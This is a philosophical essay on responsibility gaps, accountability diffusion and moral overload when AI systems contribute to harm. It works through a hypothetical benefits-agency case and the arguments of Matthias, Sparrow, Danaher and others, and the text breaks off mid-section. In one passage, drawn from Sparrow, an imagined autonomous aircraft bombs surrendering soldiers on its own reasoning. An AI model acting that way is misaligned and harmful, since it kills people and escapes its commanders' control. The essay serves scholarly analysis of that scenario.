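# Responsibility gaps, accountability diffusion and moral overload in AI systems: are they structural, or can they be patched?

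## What does it take to be responsible for what an AI system does?

Moral philosophy, law and public administration all deal with the question of who, if anyone, deserves blame, owes an explanation or has to pay when a computer system contributes to a harm. Philosophers have discussed this since the 1980s. In 2004 Andreas Matthias introduced the best-known term in the debate, arguing that a "responsibility gap" opens as people lose control over what their machines do. Two related worries are accountability diffusion, in which so many people and programs contribute to a harm that nobody effectively answers for it, and moral overload, in which somebody is blamed who had more to check than anyone could. Writers disagree about whether these problems are inherent in the technology or whether better design, management and law would remove them.

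A hypothetical case will help distinguish the terms. A government agency that pays disability benefits uses an AI system to estimate whether each claimant still qualifies. It bought the system from an outside developer, who trained it on several years of past decisions. The system recommends stopping one woman's payments. A caseworker opens her file, reads the recommendation and approves it, all in ninety seconds. But the woman still qualifies, and she falls two months behind on her rent before the agency restores her payments.

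According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), computer systems in a number of countries do much of the work of deciding on social benefits, student loans, tax returns and speeding tickets. This has shifted discretion from the officials who meet the public to the managers and computer experts who turn policy into algorithms.

There are five candidates for responsibility. The developer chose the training data and tested the system, but never saw this file. The agency bought the system and wrote the rules for its use. A manager decided how many files each caseworker must clear in a day. The caseworker pressed the button. The last candidate is the system itself. Most philosophers reject it, at least for present technology, because they think a computer cannot suffer punishment or does not understand the meaning of what it processes. But Daniel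 Dennett suggested in 1997 that a computer able to reflect on its own beliefs and desires could be morally responsible. The system stays on the list for now because several arguments about responsibility gaps depend on exactly why it fails to qualify.

### Five senses of "responsible"

All five candidates are causally responsible, which means only that they contributed to the outcome. A faulty scanner that dropped a page of the doctor's letter may be causally responsible too, but it would make no sense to resent it. Moral responsibility is a further relation to an outcome, one that makes blame, praise or a demand for reasons fitting. *Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difference with someone who flips a switch and causes an explosion they had no reason to expect. They clearly contributed to the explosion, but it is very doubtful that they are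 to blame for it.

Suppose the claimant now asks why the agency stopped her money. A person is answerable for a judgement or an act when others can fittingly demand her reasons for it. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, takes this to be the basic kind of responsibility, and describes it as the ability to explain oneself by offering a justification or an excuse. The caseworker could offer a justification (the file held no recent medical report, and the rules require one) or an excuse (she was exhausted, and understandably so). Even a poor one would be an answer. Gardner contrasts such answers with explanations like "the wind blew me sideways", which treat a person as an object that something pushed. A chart showing which inputs lowered the claimant's score looks more like this second kind of explanation. She may well want to see it, but it doesn't give her anyone's reason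 for treating her this way.

Accountability also requires an institution. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens includes possible consequences because without them the actor is merely providing information. These need not be formal sanctions, since many ombudsmen secure redress without the power to impose any. Transparency alone is not enough either, because the agency could publish its system's error rate without any particular body having the job of questioning it about that rate.

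Liability is a legal duty to pay or bear a penalty for a harm, and it may not require fault. A statute could make the agency compensate every claimant whose benefit it wrongly stops, with no inquiry into who erred. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote about accountability in computing in the 1990s, warned that people seeking liability can stop looking once they find one party to pay, which excuses the others. Accountability, in her view, applies to everyone involved.

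Usage varies. Many philosophers follow Gary Watson and use "accountability" to mean that blame and moral demands are appropriate. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) draws on a scheme by the accountability scholar M. J. Dubnick in which "liability" is the legal term, "answerability" the organisational term and "responsibility" the professional term. From here on, "accountability" has Bovens's institutional meaning.

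The distinction between forward-looking and backward-looking responsibility cuts across all of these. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a sea captain who was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew, got drunk every night, and was responsible for the loss of the ship (the story is reproduced in *Hart on Responsibility*). His responsibility for safety was a forward-looking duty that came with his role, while his responsibility for the loss looks back. In the benefits case, somebody has a duty to restore the payment on Monday morning whether or not anybody deserves blame for stopping it, and finding that person does not settle who was at fault. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) separates backward-looking gaps in responsibility from "duty gaps", where an obligation to act is missing.

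### Control, knowledge and tracing

Philosophers usually name two conditions for being morally responsible for an outcome. The control condition requires that the person had enough control over what happened. The knowledge condition, or epistemic condition, requires that the person knew, or should have known, what might happen. Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, introduce these conditions through two everyday excuses, "I couldn't help it" and "I didn't know". A kleptomaniac with a literally irresistible urge to steal can plead lack of control. A guest who talks about a surprise party in front of the person it was for can plead ignorance, provided that nobody told him it was a surprise.

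The caseworker had control in one sense, because she could have pressed "reject". An influential account by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, instead holds that a person controls an act when it comes from a process that is the person's own and that responds to reasons. The process need not recognise every good reason, but it must recognise reasons in an understandable pattern. Suppose the same file had a consultant's letter on top, stating that the illness is permanent. If the caseworker would have noticed the letter and rejected the recommendation, she controlled her approval in this sense. If she would have approved whatever the file contained, her control is in doubt but not ruled out. Fischer and Tognazzini point out that unreflective habits can respond to reasons too, and somebody who clicks through files out of habit may still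 be able to stop.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things a person may need to be aware of to meet the knowledge condition: what she is doing, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives. The caseworker knew that she was stopping a payment, that she could refuse, and what losing the money does to people. She did not know that this claimant still qualified. Most philosophers think such ignorance excuses a person only if it is not her own fault. In the encyclopedia's example, a man working at a fitness centre presses what he thinks is a light switch and starts a treadmill with a woman standing on it, who falls and breaks her arm. His ignorance might not excuse him if he had thrown away the manual unread or walked past a warning sign above the button. The caseworker's responsibility therefore depends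 heavily on whether she skipped a training session about the system's known errors or the agency never held one.

Some philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen, hold the much stricter view that ignorance is blameworthy only if it goes back to a moment when the person knowingly did wrong. Zimmerman thinks such moments are rare, and Rosen thinks they are very hard to establish. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains that, on either view, much ordinary blame lacks support. If this argument is right, there are responsibility gaps everywhere, including in offices that don't use computers. The claim that AI creates a special gap is therefore interesting only under a less demanding standard, one that makes people responsible for much that they didn't know but should have.

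Sometimes a person fails one of the conditions when the harm occurs and still seems responsible. In Fischer and Tognazzini's version of the standard drunk-driver example, Dan gets drunk at a party and runs over a pedestrian on the way home because his reflexes are too impaired to avoid it. He is still responsible, because he had control over whether to get drunk, and everyone knows, or should know, what alcohol does to driving. This reasoning, called tracing, grounds responsibility for a later outcome in an earlier choice that met both conditions.

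Tracing looks well suited to AI, where many of the important choices come early. But it is unclear how much a person must have foreseen when making the earlier choice. Manuel Vargas raises this problem with the example of Jeff, who at fifteen turns himself into a jerk to attract girls and in middle age lays off employees with gratuitous rudeness. At fifteen, Jeff could not have foreseen the layoffs. Yet he seems responsible for how he treats the employees, and if he can no longer control his rudeness, his responsibility cannot be traced to any earlier choice. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that Jeff needed to foresee only that he would treat some people badly.

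In the benefits case, the developer could not have foreseen that this woman would lose her payment this spring, but it could surely foresee that the system would wrongly flag some claimants. If that general foresight is enough, we can trace responsibility to the developer, the agency that bought the system and the manager who set the quota. If they had to foresee the particular way the system failed, we may not be able to trace it to any of them. Foreseeing errors also does not in itself make someone at fault, since an agency that expects some errors and offers a quick appeal may have acted reasonably.

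Dan's case is also simpler than the agency's because the drinker and the driver are the same man. In the agency, one person's early choice caused harm through another person's later act, so we have to check each person's control and knowledge separately. Some also doubt that culpability transfers over time. *Transferred culpability and the problem of voluntary intoxication* (2025) accepts that a person can be culpable for what happens later because of what they did earlier, but holds that this is because the earlier act caused the harm, not because culpability passes from the earlier act to the later one.

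### Three problems in one file

A responsibility gap is a case where it seems that someone should be responsible for an outcome but nobody meets the conditions. Da Silva describes the gap as the difference between how much responsibility we strongly feel there should be and how much leading theories can assign, so a gap can exist even when some people are partly responsible. There is no gap when a storm destroys a house despite every reasonable precaution, because it would be unreasonable to expect anyone to bear the blame. The benefits case would have a gap if the developer had tested the system carefully, the agency had piloted it, the manager had allowed ample time, and the file had shown the caseworker no sign of a problem, because the claimant would still feel that somebody had wronged her.

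Accountability diffusion is the spreading of responsibility over so many contributors that no forum can effectively call any of them to account. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous agents may become so diffuse that it becomes ineffective. In a variation of the case, everyone did something slightly wrong. The developer buried a known weakness in the documentation, the agency did not read that far, the manager cut the time for review, and the caseworker skipped a page. Each can blame the next, and a tribunal that asks for an explanation gets only a partial one from each.

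Moral overload means facing more moral demands than one can meet. In AI oversight, it arises when others hold a person responsible for more than she can control or check. A caseworker who spends ninety seconds on each file gets through 280 in a seven-hour day. If a proper review takes twenty minutes, she can manage only 21. A policy that makes her signature the final safeguard on all 280 makes it clear whom to blame, but nobody in her position could have reviewed them all properly.

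### What "structural" can mean

Strictly, a gap is structural if it results from the kind of system or decision procedure in use, and not merely from poor rules or management. A patch is a change in design, practice or law meant to remove a gap while the AI system stays in use. Robert Sparrow's call to prohibit autonomous weapons, made partly to avoid responsibility gaps, is therefore not a patch, because it would give up the system. In practice, writers use "structural" in three senses of different strength, and each requires a different kind of patch.

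In the strongest sense, a structural problem follows from what responsibility is and what these systems are. If responsibility requires a capacity to answer to norms, and an optimising system has no such capacity, then no audit or caseload limit will make the system responsible. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues this way but concludes that there is no gap, because all the responsibility stays with designers, deployers and operators. A structural gap therefore also requires that these people fall short of the conditions for responsibility because of how such systems work. A patch would need either a different kind of system, for which people can meet the control and knowledge conditions, or a defensible revised account of responsibility under which somebody qualifies. Compensation would not be enough; Da Silva notes that making someone pay or apologise may meet a practical need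 without removing the mismatch.

The form of a decision procedure can also create a problem, whoever or whatever takes part in it. Suppose the agency replaces the caseworker with a panel of three, and the rules stop a payment only if three separate grounds all hold. The panel votes on each ground by majority. Each member finds a different ground missing, so every ground passes by two votes to one and the payment stops. All three can truthfully say that, by their own votes, the payment should have continued. No computer is involved, and nobody is careless. According to *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees showed that a procedure of this type can avoid both gaps and what they call fragmentation of responsibility only if a single agent dictates the result. Patching this problem means changing the procedure, and the theorem suggests that the new procedure will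 have a drawback too.

In its weakest sense, "structural" refers to present incentives and organisation, such as the manager's quota or a licence under which the developer owns the software but disclaims responsibility for what it does. A gap of this kind is not structural on the strict definition, though it may be very hard to close because some organisations profit from it. Familiar patches include longer reviews, different contract terms and an official with the power to hear appeals.

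Published arguments do not always distinguish these strengths. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) use 15 papers and 27 expert interviews to identify 20 conditions under which, they argue, nobody can achieve accountability "regardless of effort". Their list includes both the inability of AI systems to bear sanctions and practitioners' lack of contact with accountability standards, which a training course might fix. They mean that no effort works while the arrangement of people, systems and institutions persists, and they acknowledge that some arrangements need deeper change than others. By that measure, even the ninety-second review, which the manager could end with a memo, makes accountability unachievable for as long as it lasts.

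## Why might nobody be to blame when a learning machine does harm?

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) argues that people lose control over learning machines because of how the machines work, so a manager can't restore it by changing procedures. Matthias begins with ordinary machines. If an operator uses a machine as the manual describes, we hold her responsible for what it does. If the machine departs from the manual, we hold the manufacturer responsible. Matthias thinks the manufacturer transfers control to the operator through the manual, because she can learn from it what the machine will do. Even a candle has an implicit manual. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

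Sometimes nobody is responsible for an accident. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle across Mars by radio, with signals taking twenty minutes to arrive. During a sandstorm, the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says we would not blame the technician, and society would bear the loss. He then supposes that the vehicle records what each stretch of ground looks like and how hard it was to cross, and uses these records to avoid difficult terrain. If it falls into a hole again, the technician can say she gave no command. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound, and that the vehicle chose its route using data it gathered after landing.

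The general argument has six steps:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which for Matthias includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. The makers and operators of learning machines cannot, even in principle, predict everything these machines will do, so they lack enough control over some of it.
3. It is therefore unjust to hold them responsible for that part of the machines' behaviour.
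4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. So, by our traditional standards, nobody is responsible for it.
6. Society must therefore either give up learning machines or face a responsibility gap.

Matthias leaves step 4 implicit. He attributes the errors to the machine but doesn't suggest blaming it. He considers giving up the machines unrealistic, because tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complicated for fixed programs. He ends by calling for a way to address the gap in moral practice and legislation, and doesn't say that we must accept it permanently.

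### How the programmer loses control

Most of Matthias's paper defends the claim about prediction and control by going through the ways of building a machine. The programmer has full control over a conventional program. She writes every statement, anyone can check them, and any error is her own.

An expert system, such as a program for diagnosing engine faults, stores facts and rules and searches them for conclusions. The programmer may not know the order of the search, so she has lost some control over how the program runs. But she can still read the rules and correct a bad one, and Matthias sees no great problem here.

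With artificial neural networks, the programmer can no longer read what the machine has learned. Training adjusts many numerical weights until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones, but the network contains no list of learned facts. A tester can present examples and watch the results, but cannot look up what the network has missed. Researchers have since developed tools for explaining such systems, but *Hidden Risks* (Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann, 2025) reports that these still only approximate how an opaque system reaches its decisions.

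Reinforcement learning, in the form Matthias discusses, also removes the distinction between training and use. His example is a bank of lifts in an office tower that learns by trial and error from the traffic in the building. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, idle lifts should learn to wait there, and they should stop doing so afterwards. If a lift strands an executive for half an hour and he misses an important meeting, the manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation. It may be possible to prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but the system will make errors on the way. The designer has to permit these errors, because a system that never tried anything new could not adapt.

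Genetic algorithms imitate evolution. To find a way through a maze, the computer generates many random sequences of left and right turns, discards those that keep hitting walls and recombines the more successful ones. The designer still decides what the symbols in a sequence stand for. In genetic programming, the computer evolves a whole program instead of a sequence of turns, and the designer no longer decides even that. Autonomous agents act where their makers cannot see them. Matthias imagines an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO that learns that galloping saves its battery and injures a child in a family's flat.

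A learning machine's surroundings shape its behaviour more as the programmer's influence shrinks. The benefits agency's system is a fairly mild case because the developer trained it on past decisions and could test the finished product before selling it. But if the agency let it go on learning from the caseworkers' approvals, it would adapt to people who spend ninety seconds on a file, and the developer could infer little about its current behaviour from last year's test results.

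Matthias thinks that having a human expert check each output would defeat the purpose of many such machines. One example is a system that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, meant for places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this meant accepting more false alarms, which can cause healthy people great expense and distress. A place with an expert available to check every result wouldn't need the machine. Other systems, such as the controls of a nuclear power plant, work too fast or with too many variables for a person to follow.

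A key step in Matthias's argument is the move from "nobody could predict this act" to "nobody had enough control". Makers can often predict how frequently a machine will err. Matthias replies in a footnote that a statistic such as "97% of elevators operate within 1% of their optimal performance" guarantees nothing about a particular lift, so it does not help to settle who is responsible. But if a developer's general foresight of errors is enough for responsibility, much of the gap disappears. Critics who blame people for deploying a machine they know to be risky start from that premise.

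Matthias also infers that there is a gap because nobody is responsible when the learning vehicle falls into its hole. To accept that, we need a reason to think somebody ought to be responsible. Nobody was responsible for the loss of the radio-controlled Mars vehicle either, and Matthias called that an accident. He says that cases like the learning vehicle's are multiplying and that our traditional ways of assigning responsibility for them offend our sense of justice, but he says little about why any one of them is worse than an accident.

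### Killer robots

Robert Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that fighting a just war requires someone who can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. In his view, killing enemies without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Without this condition, it would also be impossible to prosecute war crimes. Sparrow accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents, but he objects to weapons that would make such cases typical.

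He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and it has not malfunctioned or misunderstood an order. A human pilot who acted on the same reasons would face trial.

The programmers are at fault if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, in which case those who sent it out took on the risk. More importantly, Sparrow argues, an autonomous system can by definition make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

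Sparrow argues that the more autonomous a weapon is, the less fair it is to punish the commanding officer for what it does. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place, and is responsible when they do. Sparrow agrees that the same reasoning covers autonomous weapons if "autonomous" means only "unpredictable". He thinks it fails for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders influence what the weapon does but don't determine it.

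The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that responsible agents are fitting targets of blame and therefore of punishment, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer. We could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but this would punish it only if it suffered in a way that moved us as human suffering does, so that we would feel we had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow believes that machines will never meet this standard, though others ask whether a machine could have something to lose. Sparrow adds that replacing soldiers with robots that did meet the standard would be pointless, since we would have to mourn the robots as we mourn soldiers.

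Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Child soldiers make real choices that their commanders do not fully control, but they do not understand their actions well enough to deserve punishment. Autonomous weapons would likewise be more than tools but not responsible agents. Using them would be unfair either to the people they kill, if nobody answers for their deaths, or to the officer who takes the blame.

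Sparrow thinks that requiring a human to approve every attack would avoid the dilemma for a while. But combat is getting faster, and an enemy can jam the radio link to the human, so armies will be tempted to drop the requirement. Even a human pilot may have to rely on a computer that labels other aircraft as friend or foe, and Sparrow asks whether we can hold the pilot responsible when the label is wrong. The caseworker who approves a recommendation in ninety seconds is in a similar position, though she has no time because of the manager's quota.

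Sparrow's argument depends on what it means for a weapon to "really" choose. He concedes that the sense in which an autonomous weapon could do otherwise "must remain somewhat mysterious", and he thought the weapons of 2007 were still comparable to artillery. His argument gives the benefits agency little excuse, because a program that scores files has no apparent ends of its own, and the agency is in much the same position as an officer using artillery. Matthias's argument could still excuse the agency, because it requires only that the program be unpredictable.

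For Sparrow and Matthias, whether someone is justly held responsible depends on capacities such as control. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), Oimann and Tollon contrast this approach with a view they trace to the philosopher Peter Strawson, that our practices of holding one another responsible, including reactions such as resentment, determine who is responsible. Of the seven writers they examined, none who believed in the gap held Strawson's view, and Oimann and Tollon think this is no coincidence. If responsibility depends on practices, and practices can adapt to new machines, a lack of control need not leave a gap.

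### Four gaps in the benefits office

Even if we found someone to blame for the stopped payment, the claimant might have other complaints. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that Matthias identified only one of at least four gaps. These gaps have different causes and can arise with systems that do not learn.

The gap Matthias described is the culpability gap, in which people contribute to a wrong but each has a legitimate excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci attribute it partly to learning systems being unpredictable and opaque, and partly to the number of people involved. An automated car may depend on a driver, a manufacturer, several software suppliers, data from other drivers and at least three public agencies. Large bureaucracies produced gaps of this kind long before AI. In the benefits office case, there is a culpability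 gap only if everyone involved took reasonable care.

The moral accountability gap is a gap in answerability, which opens when an opaque system leaves people unable to explain their own choices. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis to a patient because she does not know how the software reached it. Trade secrecy can have the same effect even when the developers understand their product. When the claimant calls to ask why her money has stopped, the caseworker can say only that she agreed with the system's recommendation.

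A tribunal or parliamentary committee may not get an explanation either, and this is the public accountability gap. Much of the caseworkers' discretion has passed to computer experts, whose work such bodies rarely see and who often work for private companies with no political duty to explain themselves. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors who could not or would not say why systems for allocating welfare in some American states had failed. Public bodies also pass data to one another. If the benefits agency's system relied on a wrong entry from the tax office, the claimant may not know which of them to ask for a correction.

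The active responsibility gap arises before any harm occurs, when people fail to see or fulfil their duty to prevent it. An engineer at the developer may believe that her job is to make the system accurate, and that the agency is responsible for what happens to people the system gets wrong. The caseworker may know that she ought to read the whole file, but lack the training or the nerve to defy the quota. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci attribute the engineer's failure to professional education, business culture and the lack of a settled idea of what engineers are for. The caseworker's failure comes from poor training and pressure from above.

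The word "gap" now covers more than it did for Matthias, who used it for cases where nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. An engineer who overlooks a duty she should have recognised may well meet those conditions, and we could reasonably blame her. Of the four gaps, only the culpability gap is clearly of Matthias's kind, so it is the only one his argument, if sound, would establish.

### The wish to punish

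John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), considers what happens when people look for someone to punish and find nobody who deserves it. He separates this from compensation, which he thinks the law can handle fairly easily. An insurance fund, or a rule that makes companies pay regardless of fault, could restore the claimant's money and cover her rent arrears, but there would still be nobody who deserves punishment.

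Danaher's argument starts from psychology. In experiments, people punish those who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off. Studies by Carlsmith and Darley suggest that people fit the punishment to the seriousness of the wrong and the blameworthiness of the offender, even when they say they care more about deterrence. As robots take on more tasks, they will cause more harm, and people will want to punish someone for it. But the robots lack the mental states that would make punishment deserved. Their makers mostly lack them too, since retribution, on Danaher's view, requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence rather than ordinary carelessness.

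A retribution gap can therefore exist even where somebody is at fault. If forty engineers each made a small mistake, each deserves a little blame, but the total may still fall far short of the blame people want after a death. Danaher admits that a strict believer in retribution would see no gap here, since nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it.

Danaher expects three consequences. First, people may punish scapegoats, and companies may help them do so. A study he cites, by Kim and Hinds, found that people blamed a delivery robot more when it had more autonomy and less when it explained what it was doing, which could tempt a manufacturer to design robots that attract the blame. Second, if courts keep failing to find a culprit, the public may lose respect for the law, and some may turn to vigilantism. Third, opponents of retribution may find a readier audience for approaches that aim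 to reduce harm. The experiments Danaher relies on mainly show how people punish other people. They leave open how strongly people would want to punish anyone for an error by a benefits system, which probably depends on whether they see the error as somebody's act or as bad luck.

### What victims lose

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci list some practical problems that a culpability gap causes. People who can count on a good excuse have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to be compensated. Victims also have nobody to resent, which may leave them feeling helpless or sceptical that anyone can ever put wrongs right.

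Rebera and colleagues describe a related injury, hermeneutic harm, which they define as emotional and psychological pain from a prolonged inability to make sense of an event in one's life. According to psychological research they draw on, people compare what happened to them with their general expectations of how the world works and how others should treat them. When the two clash, a person can revise her view of the event or her expectations. The benefits claimant might decide that she must have filled in a form wrongly, or that the agency doesn't really read people's files. Either explanation could bring her some peace, even if it is false. If she finds no explanation that fits, she remains distressed as well as out of money.

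Not all explanations help. In one scenario from Rebera and colleagues, a bank's AI system refuses a loan to the owner of an apparently healthy business. The bank sends her a huge data file that she cannot read, then invites her to a meeting where its technicians cannot tell her how particular parts of her application affected the result. In another version, a bank manager goes through the application with her, answers her objections and suggests other sources of credit. She still gets no loan and may still think the criteria unfair, but she can make sense of the refusal, partly because the manager has treated her with respect.

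Even a perfect explanation sometimes fails to satisfy the person harmed. Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian because it calculates that stopping would cause a pile-up. The pedestrian may understand the calculation and still be unable to accept that a machine weighed her safety in this way.

Finding out who was responsible can matter greatly to victims. Rebera and colleagues recall Babalwa Mhlauli, whose father was tortured and murdered in apartheid South Africa, and who told the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission: "We do want to forgive, but we don't know whom to forgive." But a missing culprit is only one source of hermeneutic harm. If an inquiry found the caseworker at fault, the claimant would have someone to blame, but she might still not understand how an office that had her file could stop her money. Rebera (2024) argues in *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* that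 AI can cause hermeneutic harm whether or not responsibility gaps are real, so victims' distress is not in itself evidence of a gap. The evidence for such distress comes from research on events such as bereavement and unsolved murders. The AI cases are mostly invented, and it is unclear how common the harm is among people turned down by an AI system.

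## Why is influence on an outcome not enough for responsibility?

Influence on an outcome is not enough to make a system responsible for it, though it is natural to blame the system if everyone in the benefits office has a good excuse. Without its recommendation to stop the payment, the caseworker would have had nothing to approve. Computer scientists can measure this kind of influence quite exactly, but their measures also give high scores to things nobody would think of blaming.

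### Measuring influence

Under the simplest test for causation, the counterfactual test, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) uses an election to show where this test fails. If Mr B beats Mr G by six votes to five, each of Mr B's voters caused the win, because he would have lost if any one of them had switched. If he wins 11–0, no single switch would change the result, so the test implies that nobody's vote caused it.

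Chockler and Halpern use a more permissive test, which Halpern had developed with Judea Pearl. Roughly, a vote is a cause if the result would have depended on it in some variation of what happened. Suppose five of the eleven had voted for Mr G. Mr B would have won 6–5, and each of his remaining votes would have been decisive. Any of the eleven voters could have been among those six, so all eleven votes are causes. Further conditions narrow the test. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock smashes it first, her throw is a cause and his is not, even though his would have smashed it a moment later.

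A factor's degree of causal responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of changes that would make the factor decisive. In the 11–0 vote, five other people must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. In a 1001–0 vote, each would score 1/501. In the 6–5 vote, k is zero and each majority voter scores 1, while Mr G's five voters score 0 because they did not cause his defeat. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes these scores as capturing how critical each cause was. They are not shares of a fixed total, since all six majority voters in the 6–5 vote score 1.

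In the benefits case, the payment stops only if the system recommends stopping it and the caseworker approves, so each is decisive and scores 1. If the system recommended stopping the payment only because a faulty scanner had dropped a page of the doctor's letter, the scanner's fault also scores 1. If the agency replaces the caseworker with a panel of three that decides by majority, and all three approve, one member would have to switch before another's vote became decisive. Each member therefore scores 1/2, while the scanner's fault still scores 1.

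This arithmetic is correct, and Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure to find weak points in engineered systems, where the outcome depends entirely on a component with a score of 1. The agency could learn from the scanner's score that it needs a second check on scanned letters. But Chockler and Halpern deliberately left intentions and alternative actions out of their definitions, though they say both seem necessary for moral questions. In their example, President Truman was certainly responsible in part for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but to decide whether he acted wrongly we must also consider what else he could have done.

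The scores also depend on how we model the case. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) gives the example of a forest fire that follows a lightning strike and a dropped match. If either could have started the fire alone, each scores 1/2. If the wood was so wet that the fire needed both, each scores 1. Halpern considers this dependence an advantage because people can then argue about which model better describes the world. Suppose the agency insists that the caseworker would have stopped the payment anyway, because the file held no recent medical report. On that model, the system's score falls from 1 to 1/2. The agency has a motive to prefer this model if it wants to play down the system's part, so the claimant should ask whether the model is accurate.

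### What the agent believed

Chockler and Halpern partly account for knowledge with a second measure, the *degree of blame*. To calculate it, we take each situation the agent considered possible before acting, multiply her degree of causal responsibility in that situation by the probability she gave it, and add up the results. Imagine a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen, one with live bullets and nine with blanks, none of whom knows which he has. After they fire, the marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A marksman who fired the fatal shot but had been certain that he had blanks would have a degree of blame of 0.

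Suppose the caseworker thinks one recommendation in twenty is wrong. Her approval is decisive whenever the recommendation is wrong, so her degree of blame for wrongly stopping the payment is 1/20. But suppose she ought to have read a consultant's letter that would have made her almost sure the claimant still qualified. We could then use the beliefs she should have had, and the figure would be close to 1. Chockler and Halpern allow both calculations. They imagine a lawyer arguing that a doctor should have known about a drug's side effects because the medical literature describes them. The formula does not determine which set of beliefs to use, so the problem of culpable ignorance remains.

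The formula also requires only probabilities, which the benefits system has. If the system estimated a 1 in 20 chance that the claimant still qualified, the formula would give it a degree of blame of 1/20. Yet it would be odd to conclude that the system is as much to blame as the caseworker. When we say that the caseworker should have known better, we mean that she fell short of a standard that applied to her, but when we say it of the system, we most likely mean that the developer should have trained it better.

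*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) offers a fuller definition, meant to apply to AI systems and to be usable by them when choosing what to do. Under this definition, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it had control over its action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently.

The causal condition requires the action to belong to a set of actual conditions that together guaranteed the outcome, and that would not guarantee it without the action. The influence may pass through a chain of such steps. There must also have been an alternative action that would not have caused the outcome by the same route or any part of it. Beckers adds this last requirement because of a case in which one assassin holds his fire and a second assassin's bullet kills the victim. If the first assassin had fired, his bullet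 would have knocked the victim out of the second bullet's path, so without the requirement his failure to shoot would count as a cause of the death.

An agent meets the knowledge condition if it believed either that some alternative would have made the outcome less likely, or that an alternative would have left the outcome just as likely but made the agent less likely to be its cause. The second case covers members of a firing squad who are each certain that the others will kill the prisoner. None of them can change the probability of his death, but Beckers finds it unacceptable to conclude that nobody is responsible.

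Beckers gives the likelihood of the outcome priority over the likelihood that the agent's choice causes it. In another example, an assassin turns on a switch, which raises the chance that a bomb explodes from 60% to 100%. Because of the bomb's wiring, this also lowers the chance that his choice will cause the explosion from 60% to 40%. Beckers still holds him responsible because he knowingly made the explosion more likely.

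This definition separates the benefits system from the scanner. If we treat the system's estimate as a belief, the system meets the knowledge condition, because it gave some probability to the claimant still qualifying and could have recommended continuing her payment. The scanner doesn't meet the condition, because it estimates nothing. However, the system would meet it whenever it recommended stopping a payment and there was any chance of error, even if the evidence strongly supported the recommendation. Beckers can accept this, because responsibility in this sense is weaker than blame. To decide on blame, we would also have to consider how bad the outcome was, whether it prevented something worse, and what the agent would have had to sacrifice to act differently.

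A more serious limitation is that Beckers assumes an AI system controls any action that results from the correct operation of its program, whereas Fischer and Ravizza hold that control requires a process that responds to reasons. Beckers's definition may well be useful to an engineer who wants a system to avoid causing harm. But it can't show that the system can bear the blame that people escape in Matthias's cases, because whether such a machine has the right kind of control is part of the dispute.

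### Free will without moral understanding

The philosopher Christian List gives a more demanding account of a machine's control in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025). He argues that anything has free will if it meets three conditions. It must be an intentional agent, which acts towards goals based on states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities to choose from. And it must have causal control, meaning that those beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. For example, when a committee member votes by raising her arm, her intention makes the difference if she would still have raised her arm in similar circumstances with that intention, but would not have done so without it.

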